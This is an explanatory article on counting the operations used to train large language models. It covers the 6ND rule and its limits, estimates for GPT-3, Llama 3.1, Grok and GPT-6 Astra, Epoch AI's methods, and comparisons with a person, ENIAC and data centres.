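# The computation behind frontier language models, compared with human reading and simple machines

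## How the operations in a training run are counted

Companies build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through a long calculation called training. According to *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a lesson for general readers, a person reading day and night would need more than 2,600 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a model that OpenAI described in 2020. The lesson also estimates that someone doing a billion additions and multiplications every second would need well over 100 million years to do the arithmetic for training the largest models.

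The reading figure depends on a count of words, and the arithmetic figure on a count of operations. Readers can check both by multiplication once they know a few terms and one rule of thumb that researchers have used since 2020.

### Tokens, parameters and prediction

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. To produce an answer, a program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

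Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is a single token and "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". For English, OpenAI suggests estimating three-quarters of a word, or about four characters, per token, though the ratio varies a little between collections of text. The web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. Other languages can have quite different ratios.

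The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by others called parameters, and adds up the products. It repeats this in each layer, and the last layer produces the probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which Sanderson and Sun compare to dials on a very big machine. The parameters determine how the model behaves, but nobody sets them by hand. They start at random values, so at first the model produces gibberish.

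Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters. The model reads a stretch of real text and predicts the next token at each position, so a stretch of 2,000 tokens gives about 2,000 predictions. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It pools the corrections from many stretches, called a batch, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true tokens more likely. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used stretches of 2,048 tokens and worked up to batches of 3.2 million tokens. The whole run covered 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 100,000 rounds of adjustment.

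### Why the rule is six operations

Numbers this large are usually written as powers of ten. 10^9 is a one followed by nine zeros, or a billion, and 10^12 is a trillion. The largest training runs now use close to 10^27 operations, which is a billion billion billion. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 10^9 × 10^12 = 10^21, and dividing means subtracting them.

An operation here means one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is usually abbreviated as FLOP, for floating-point operation. Floating point is the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. The definition in Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) also includes subtraction and division, but most of the operations in a language model are multiplications and additions.

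To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. This count is slightly too high, because adding up three products takes only two additions, so three parameters need five operations instead of six. But a typical sum inside GPT-3 has 12,288 products, so one missing addition makes almost no difference. Every token has to pass through the entire model, which uses each parameter once (Liu, 2023, *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*), so a prediction from a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

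Working out the corrections costs twice as much. The program goes backwards from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs answers to two questions:

- How would the error change if each parameter were slightly larger? The answer tells the program which way to turn the dial.
- How would the error change if each number coming in from the previous layer were slightly larger? Without this answer, the program could not go on to correct the previous layer.

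Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the original prediction, so each adds another 2N. The first layer has nothing before it, so it doesn't need the calculation for incoming numbers, but this saving is too small to matter in a deep model. Adjusting the parameters takes a few more operations per parameter, but this happens only once per batch, so the amount added per token is negligible when spread over 3.2 million tokens.

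Two operations for the prediction and four for the corrections make six. For a model with N parameters that processes D tokens in training, the total number of operations C is therefore

C = 6 × N × D, or C = 6ND for short.

Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in 2020, and it is still standard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *UberWeb* (2026) both use it.

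D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only 44% of the filtered web pages that made up the largest part of its text. Its total of 300 billion tokens therefore differs from both the size of the collection and the amount of distinct text the model saw.

### GPT-3 worked through

With 175 billion parameters (1.75 × 10^11) and 300 billion tokens (3 × 10^11), the sum runs as follows.

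| | Operations per token | Operations in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (2 per parameter) | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| Corrections (4 per parameter) | 7.0 × 10^11 | 2.10 × 10^23 |
| Total (6 per parameter) | 1.05 × 10^12 | 3.15 × 10^23 |

Training GPT-3 takes about 1.05 trillion operations per token, so its 300 billion training tokens take about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 because they use a more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion instead of 175 billion.

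That agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because Brown and colleagues used the same rule. A better test is to add up every operation in a model, layer by layer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports such counts for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An error of at most 10% is small for this field, where even the figures Epoch AI labels most confident may be three times too high or too low.

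### Where the rule goes wrong

Most of the operations that 6ND leaves out are in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. These operations multiply numbers computed from the text by each other. They involve no parameters, so a rule that counts operations per parameter cannot include them. The number of these operations also grows with the length of the text, because later tokens are compared with more earlier ones.

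*CWM* (2025) calculates that attention adds 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the stretch of text in tokens, d is how many numbers represent each token, and L is the number of layers. GPT-3 has d = 12,288 and L = 96, and it trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens. Attention therefore adds about 1.4 × 10^10 operations to the roughly one trillion others per token, an increase of 1.4%. This is an overestimate, because half of GPT-3's layers applied attention only to nearby tokens. Brown and colleagues left attention out of their count, saying that it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

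Leaving out attention causes large errors when the texts are long. By the same formula, if a model of GPT-3's shape trained on stretches of about 148,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, attention would take as much computation as everything else, and 6ND would give half the true figure. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calculates that, for models of the same proportions, attention's share is proportional to the length of the text and falls with the cube root of the parameter count, so a model eight times as large has half the relative error at the same text length. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) notes that in small models attention can take more computation than everything else.

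Papers also differ on which parameters to count in N. Every model contains a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry in it takes no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues leave the table out of N. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* includes it, while *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) excludes it but counts the final layer, which produces the probabilities. The table holds roughly 0.6 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so including it hardly changes N. But it makes up almost a third of the 125 million parameters in the smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained alongside GPT-3.

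A much bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models. Most of their parameters are in blocks called experts, and a small component of the model selects a few experts for each token. The other experts aren't used on that token, so N must count only the parameters that are active on each token, as it does in both *UberWeb* and Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would make the estimate 31 times too large.

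### Counts and speeds

FLOP is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The count equals the speed multiplied by the time. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many authors write FLOPs for the count and FLOPS for the speed.

The H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) multiplies that by the 3,600 seconds in an hour to get 3.56 × 10^18 operations, the most that one H100 can do in an hour. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. A single H100 running at peak speed would need 3.17 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years, to do that many.

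In practice, the single chip would need more than ten years, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. At 40%, the chip would need 25 years. A thousand H100s working in parallel at that rate would finish in about nine days and perform the same number of operations.

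The petaflop/s-day is a common unit for counting operations, although its name looks like a speed. It is the work that a machine doing 10^15 operations per second completes in a day of 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 operations.

Researchers who know which chips a company used and for how long can also estimate the operations without knowing N or D. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and an assumed utilisation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied both methods to Seq2Seq, an early translation network. Counting operations gave 0.085 petaflop/s-days, and the hardware estimate gave 0.093, based on eight chips running for ten days at an assumed 33% utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where the details are public, because the utilisation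 is often a guess.

### One step or two

Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, so some authors, and some software that measures how much work a program does, count the pair as one operation. That convention would halve every total in this field, making GPT-3's 1.57 × 10^23 operations.

Either way of counting a multiplication and addition pair works if it is used consistently. Chip makers count the pair as two operations when they state peak speeds, and Epoch AI does the same so that its totals are comparable with those speeds. Dividing a total that counts the pair as one operation by a speed that counts it as two gives half the correct time. In the popular comparison, Sanderson and Sun specify a billion "additions and multiplications" per second, which counts each separately, as the six in 6ND does.

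Epoch AI also counts each operation as one FLOP regardless of how precise the numbers are. Training programs often store numbers in 16 bits where older ones used 32, and chips process the shorter numbers faster.

### What the total covers

Researchers normally use "training compute" to mean the operations that went into the final version of a model, excluding earlier experiments. For GPT-3, a small part of that extra work is on record, because Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on 300 billion tokens each to see how performance changed with size. Together these took about 4.4 × 10^22 operations, equal to 14% of the main run. Companies rarely publish anything about their other trial runs.

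Failed and interrupted runs add to the total. In 2021 a team at Meta trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 1,024 chips. Liu reports that the job took three months and about 90 restarts, when 33 days of uninterrupted running would have been enough. Liu infers that such problems multiply the computing cost by two or three. The multiplier for operations is probably smaller, because some of the lost time was spent replacing broken machines, and idle chips cost money but do no arithmetic.

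Using a finished model requires predictions but no corrections, so a model with N parameters takes 2N operations per token in use, compared with 6N in training. GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens for its users before using it had taken as many operations as training it.

When D is the text of the main run, the rule 6ND counts only the operations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train the model in further stages, because being good at continuing a web page doesn't make it a good assistant. The most important of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sanderson and Sun describe the version in which human workers flag unhelpful answers.

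Reinforcement learning is counted separately because the model must generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up three parts. For a model with N parameters, generating the answers takes 2N operations per token. A fixed reference copy of the model, used for comparison, then processes the same tokens, which takes another 2N if the copy is the same size. Training on the tokens takes the usual 6N. The total is about 10N operations per generated token, compared with 6N per token of pretraining text. How much this adds to the whole training run depends on how many tokens the developer generates. GPT-3's total of 3.14 × 10^23 operations includes no reinforcement learning, because Brown and colleagues tested the model straight after pretraining.

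## Estimating the largest runs: from Llama 3.1 to GPT-6 Astra

Anyone can work out GPT-3's training compute, because Brown and colleagues published its parameter and token counts. Most developers of leading models no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate from chips, costs or test scores. Meta, however, published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to estimate its training compute from its parameter and token counts and then check the result against the chips used.

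### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule from the previous section gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 operations,

about 120 times the total for GPT-3. Epoch AI gets 3.8 × 10^25 by the same method and labels the figure "high-precision". Its other two labels are "low-precision" and "speculative".

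The hardware estimate starts from the 30.84 million H100-hours of training listed in Meta's model card, the data sheet that accompanies the model. One H100 can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the chips could have done 1.10 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. Meta's paper on the model reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, which reduces the estimate to between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations, 10% to 25% more than 6ND gives.

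Interruptions and attention explain most of the gap. Meta measured utilisation while the training program was running, but chips also use up hours when a run stops and restarts. During one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 466 interruptions, and the chips spent a little over 90% of the time on useful training. 6ND also leaves out attention. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, represents each token with 16,384 numbers and was trained mostly on stretches of 8,192 tokens. By the formula in the previous section, attention adds about 10^11 operations per token to the 2.43 × 10^12 from 6ND, or 4%.

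| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Operations |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| 6ND plus attention | 3.95 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.39 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours at 40% utilisation, less 10% for lost time | 3.95 × 10^25 |

The exact match is partly luck, because 40% and 10% are round numbers. Across the range of utilisation Meta reported, the corrected hardware estimate runs from 3.8 to 4.2 × 10^25. Still, the two calculations share almost no inputs and agree to within about 10%, which is as good as estimates of this kind get.

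### GPT-4 and the problem of utilisation

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving its parameter count, its token count or the chips it used. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100, for 90 to 100 days.

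An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 25,000 of them would do 6.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and 6.7 × 10^25 in 100 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the total is between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI also worked from hardware and duration, and labels its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 "low-precision". That estimate corresponds to a utilisation of about a third.

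Utilisation is hard to guess because it varies widely between runs. The podcast and newsletter Latent Space puts it at about 21% for GPT-3, 32% for Google DeepMind's Gopher and 46% for Google's PaLM. One of its guests thinks the best companies now reach 60% to 70%, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could be below 10%. Two analysts who knew only a run's chip count and dates could therefore make estimates that differ by a factor of six.

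The peak speed can also be uncertain, because it depends on the type of chip and the number format used in training. When a developer reports neither, Epoch AI makes assumptions based on the institution and the year. For a Google model, it might assume the generation of Google's own chips that was current at the time. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format can double or halve the estimate.

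### Working back from test scores

Sometimes a company discloses nothing useful about either the model or the chips. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from the model's test results, a procedure called imputation, the statistical term for filling in a missing value. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so a score carries some information about the computation behind it. Epoch AI describes the steps:

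1. Collect scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Some of the models must have known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve to the models with known compute, showing how the score rises as computation increases.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the score of the model in question, and read off the computation there.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

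This gave 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To test the procedure, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the procedure gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations against a true value of 3.8 × 10^25. It did much worse on DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, giving 4.6 × 10^24 against a true value of 1.0 × 10^24.

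Part of this trouble is that the curve is nearly flat near the top, where a model already answers almost every question correctly, so a difference of one or two points in the score can correspond to a very large difference in computation. Developers also keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of operations, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the computation used by a newer one. Epoch AI reduced this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but it still declined to estimate a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was too recent. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because their scores depend on computation during use as well as during training.

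Imputed figures also cannot serve as evidence that more computation produces better scores, because the method of imputing them relies on that assumption. A chart of computation against ability has to leave them out, because including them would make the result partly circular.

Other indirect estimates start from training costs or comparisons with other models. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by the price of renting chips. Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars led to a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25, the amount Inflection had reported for its previous model, because the new one performed better. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate, which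 itself rests on a leak, carries over into this kind of calculation.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations. The estimate is 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI based it on the training time, the hardware xAI had available, and statements by the company and by Musk, and labels it "high-precision".

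Epoch AI estimated the computation behind Grok 4 from what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days, and approximately 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI gives no numerical range, but warns of "significant uncertainty" because the public statements it relied on "are often vague".

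The two figures for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10^26 operations, don't fit together very well. At peak speed with 16-bit numbers, those hours would allow 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so the second figure implies a utilisation of 57%. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical, which would give only 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations. xAI may have used faster 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or the two figures may rest on different assumptions. If xAI's utilisation was as low as 10%, the same hours would give less than 10^26 operations.

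Reinforcement learning makes Grok 4's computation even harder to estimate. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computation on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The effect on the total depends on how much of Grok 3's computation went to reinforcement learning. If everything else stayed the same size, Grok 4 would reach 5.0 × 10^26 operations with a 1% share in Grok 3, in line with the published estimate, or 8.7 × 10^26 with a 10% share.

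### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 2 December, Our World in Data reported that it had the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10^26. The phrase "close to 10^27" comes from this estimate.

The figure reached a wide audience through Aatish Bhatia's interactive *New York Times* article "What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math," published on 15 October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats two of its numbers: 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing 9.4 × 10^26 by 1.8 × 10^19 gives 52 million, which agrees with the "over 50 million times" in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). These articles are not independent evidence, because the *Times* took its numbers from Epoch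 AI and the other two took theirs from the *Times*.

None of these accounts gives a method or an error range for the Astra estimate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count. Without it, outsiders cannot apply 6ND. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). GPUs are the chips that do the training, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified these as Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

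That is enough for a rough check. A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 2.5 times that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 10^20 operations a second, so 9.4 × 10^26 operations would take 109 days. The same run would take 87 days at 50% utilisation and 145 days at 30%. Three to five months is quite plausible for a flagship model. But the check can't rule out very different totals, because OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. At 40% utilisation, two months would give 5 × 10^26 operations and six months 1.6 × 10^27.

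Two other calculations from Epoch AI's staff make a total of this size look feasible. Josh You, a researcher there, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 H100 chips. 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs are as fast as 250,000 H100s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times in a month. Twenty runs of 2.1 × 10^25 operations come to 4.2 × 10^26, so that site could have finished a run of Astra's estimated size in a little over two months.

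### The models without a figure

Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950 and counts 1,102 models as "notable", for example because they set a new record on some task or came into wide use. About half have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence from that list may have more to do with what it publishes than with how much compute it uses.

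In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for every public model trained with at least 10^25 operations and found 33. It gave no figure for eight of them, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judged from their performance and their developers' hardware that they probably exceeded 10^25. Another 22 models probably fell below the line, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

Charts made from the database hide this problem because Epoch AI's explorer can show only models that have an estimate. The highest dot on the chart is the largest run anyone has estimated, and there may well be a larger one without an estimate. An outside guess puts a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about 40% more than GPT-6 Astra. The guess is based on the data centres and chips available that year and relies on many assumptions, and Anthropic has published nothing to settle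 it. The Astra estimate is also uncertain enough that a 40% difference is too small to rank the two models with any confidence.

### How fast the totals have grown

Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which means it doubles every 5.7 months. For frontier language models, meaning those with the most training compute at the time of their release, Epoch AI finds growth of about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. At 5-fold a year, the doubling time is 5.2 months.

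The rates differ mainly because they describe different sets of models. The notable models come from every branch of AI, and many are fairly small systems that mattered for reasons other than size. The frontier models are only those near the top, where a few companies have raised their spending very quickly. Epoch AI's definition of "frontier" also varies, from the ten largest models by training compute at release in one analysis to the top five elsewhere. The periods differ too, with one rate starting ten years before the other. And 4.3 lies within the range of 4 to 6, so the data don't clearly show that the frontier has grown faster.

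Small differences in an annual growth rate compound. Over six years, 4.3-fold annual growth multiplies the total by about 6,300, and 5-fold growth by about 15,600. The choice of starting point can matter even more, as OpenAI's series of models shows. The rates below come from the estimates already given and the models' release dates.

| Period | Increase in training compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
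| GPT-1 (June 2018) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 17,000-fold | about 150-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 67-fold | 4.5-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 45-fold | 3.0-fold |

Training compute in the *New York Times* comparison grew 50-million-fold, by a factor of 17,000 from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in May 2020 and by a factor of 3,000 in the six years after that. GPT-1 was a small experiment, so OpenAI could scale it up enormously without spending much by today's standards. Growth has been uneven since GPT-3 too. For example, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

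The highest known estimate has grown more slowly still. It roughly doubled in 19 months, from 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 to 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra. At 5-fold a year, it would have grown almost 13-fold, to about 6 × 10^27.

Missing figures could account for some of the shortfall, but growth could also have slowed because training competes for chips with experiments and with running models for customers. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year Transformer published its article. A pretraining run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 800,000 H100s running for months. Even a smaller run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

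## A machine that does a billion operations a second

The figure of 100 million years comes from an animation that the Computer History Museum (2024) worked on with 3Blue1Brown, Sanderson's channel of mathematics videos, for an exhibit about chatbots. The exhibit opened on 20 November 2024, the same date as the written lesson. Before giving the figure, Sanderson and Sun ask readers to guess it, and suggest a year or 10,000 years.

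A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine doing 10^9 operations a second does 3.16 × 10^16 in a year. In 10,000 years it would do 3.16 × 10^20, enough to train a very small language model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.25 × 10^20 operations for training the smallest version of GPT-3, which has 125 million parameters. In 100 million years the machine would do 3.16 × 10^24.

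The largest models of November 2024 were well past that. Llama 3.1 405B, released four months earlier, would take 1.2 billion years to train on this machine, so Sanderson and Sun could have said "over a billion years". But their actual claim would have been wrong two years earlier. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, or 79 million years on this machine. The claim would also be wrong for GPT-3, which would take only 10 million years.

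The table below converts the totals from the previous section, plus PaLM's, into years. The last column is for a machine that does a billion multiply-and-add pairs a second, each pair counting as one step.

| Model | Operations | Years at a billion operations a second | Years at a billion pairs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 million | 5 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 79 million | 40 million |
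| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 670 million | 330 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 16 billion | 8 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 30 billion | 15 billion |

GPT-6 Astra would take the machine roughly twice the age of the universe, which is about 13.8 billion years. This comparison is uncertain because the previous section's range for the total, based on a run of two to six months, corresponds to 16 to 51 billion years. Counting pairs as single steps would reduce the low end to 8 billion years, less than the age of the universe. Under all of these assumptions, the machine would need billions of years.

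### Slower and faster machines

A billion operations a second is an arbitrary speed, far too fast for a person and very slow for a modern chip. A different constant speed would change every figure in the table by the same factor, so GPT-6 Astra would still take 3,000 times as long as GPT-3.

A person doing one operation a second would need a billion times as many years as the table shows, or 30 quintillion (3 × 10^19) years for GPT-6 Astra. Few people could work that fast. The 16-bit numbers common in training have two or three significant digits, so a typical multiplication is something like 3.14 × 0.27. If all 8.2 billion people alive did one operation a second without sleeping, they would be about eight times as fast as the billion-per-second machine, and would finish GPT-3 in 1.2 million years and GPT-6 Astra in 3.6 billion.

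ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take 2 trillion years. The true figure would be several times higher, because ENIAC took about 14 times as long to multiply two ten-digit numbers as to add them. It also couldn't have stored the model, since its electronic memory held only twenty numbers and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

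An H100 at its peak speed is about a million times as fast as the imagined machine. It would still take 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B and 30,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra. It would also run short of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and Llama's parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a single chip would spend most of its time fetching parameters from elsewhere.

Companies therefore train on many chips in one data centre. In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the site in Lee's calculation, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That amounts to 4.8 × 10^26 operations a month, or 1.8 × 10^20 a second. Musk's company SpaceXAI owns a larger site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page updated in late November 2026, puts it at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which would do about 5.8 × 10^20 operations a second at 40% utilisation. Several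 companies, including Anthropic, share the site, so a single run is unlikely to use all of it.

| Machine | Operations per second | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 10 quadrillion years | 1.2 quintillion years | 30 quintillion years |
| ENIAC, at its speed for additions | 5,000 | 2 trillion years | 240 trillion years | 6 quadrillion years |
| The billion-per-second machine | 10^9 | 10 million years | 1.2 billion years | 30 billion years |
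| Everyone alive | 8.2 × 10^9 | 1.2 million years | 150 million years | 3.6 billion years |
| One H100 at peak speed | 9.89 × 10^14 | 10 years | 1,200 years | 30,000 years |
| Fairwater Atlanta, December 2025 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 28 minutes | 2.4 days | 59 days |
| Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation | 5.8 × 10^20 | 9 minutes | 18 hours | 19 days |

Nobody could actually train GPT-3 in 28 minutes at Fairwater Atlanta. Lee's figure is for 23 runs side by side, each taking a month, and a site that can do that can't necessarily finish one run 23 times as fast. Training GPT-3 took roughly 100,000 successive rounds of adjustment, so to finish in 28 minutes, each round would have to take less than 20 milliseconds. In each round, the program has to go forwards through 96 layers and back again, which would leave about a tenth of a millisecond per layer in each direction. A message between distant chips can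 take up a good part of that time.

### The longest chain of steps

The imagined machine does one operation at a time, so its running time depends only on the total number of operations. Real computers do many operations at once, as long as none of them needs another's result. However many chips a company buys, the run takes at least as long as its longest chain of operations that each depend on the one before. The length of this chain can't be calculated from the number of operations alone.

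Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has enough detail for a rough estimate. The chain has three levels.

The first is the sequence of updates. Each batch of text has to wait until the program has adjusted the parameters for the previous one. Meta used batches of 4 million tokens for the first 252 million tokens, 8 million until the model had processed 2.87 trillion, and 16 million from then on. With 15.6 trillion tokens in all, that makes

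63 + 359,000 + 796,000 ≈ 1.15 million updates.

This fits with Meta's schedule for the size of the adjustments, which covered 1.2 million updates.

Within each update, the layers run one after another because each needs the output of the one below. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and the corrections then pass back through them in reverse order. That makes 252 passes through a layer per update, and about 290 million in the whole run.

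The third level is the arithmetic inside a layer, which is mostly long sums of products. A typical sum here has 16,384 products, so the imagined machine would need 32,767 operations to compute it (16,384 multiplications and 16,383 additions). With enough processors, the same sum takes 15 steps. The first step does all the multiplications at once, and the other 14 add the results in pairs, turning 16,384 products into 8,192 sums, then 4,096, and so on down to a single number.

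A layer does about six of these calculations in succession, with between 7 and 16 rounds of addition in each, plus some rescaling in between. Going through a layer therefore takes somewhere between 100 and 200 steps, and the way back is of similar length. Taking 200 for both directions, the longest chain in the run is

290 million × 200 = 5.8 × 10^10 steps.

At a billion steps a second, that takes 58 seconds.

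So the same training run takes 1.2 billion years if a machine does its operations one at a time, and about a minute if it does as many as possible at once, even though each operation takes just as long. Neither time is realistic. Finishing in a minute would require hundreds of trillions of processors, all able to exchange numbers instantly. In Meta's cluster, a message between distant chips could take tens of microseconds. If every pass through a layer had to wait 20 microseconds for one message, the waiting alone would take 1.6 hours.

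The length of the chain also depends on choices that barely change the total number of operations, such as batch size. If Meta had kept to batches of 4 million tokens throughout, the run would have needed 3.9 million updates instead of 1.15 million, making the chain more than three times as long. Meta began with small batches because they made training more stable, and moved to larger ones for efficiency. A larger batch gives a more accurate correction, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly changes it, and the operations used on that text are mostly wasted.

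### From a billion years to 78 days

GPUs began as graphics processors. Drawing a picture means doing the same calculation for millions of separate points, so their designers put thousands of small arithmetic units on one chip and had them work at the same time. The same design suits training a language model, because most of the work is multiplication and addition that can happen in any order.

An H100 is hardly faster than the imagined machine when each step depends on the one before, because its clock ticks a little under two billion times a second. Its advantage comes from doing about half a million operations at every tick.

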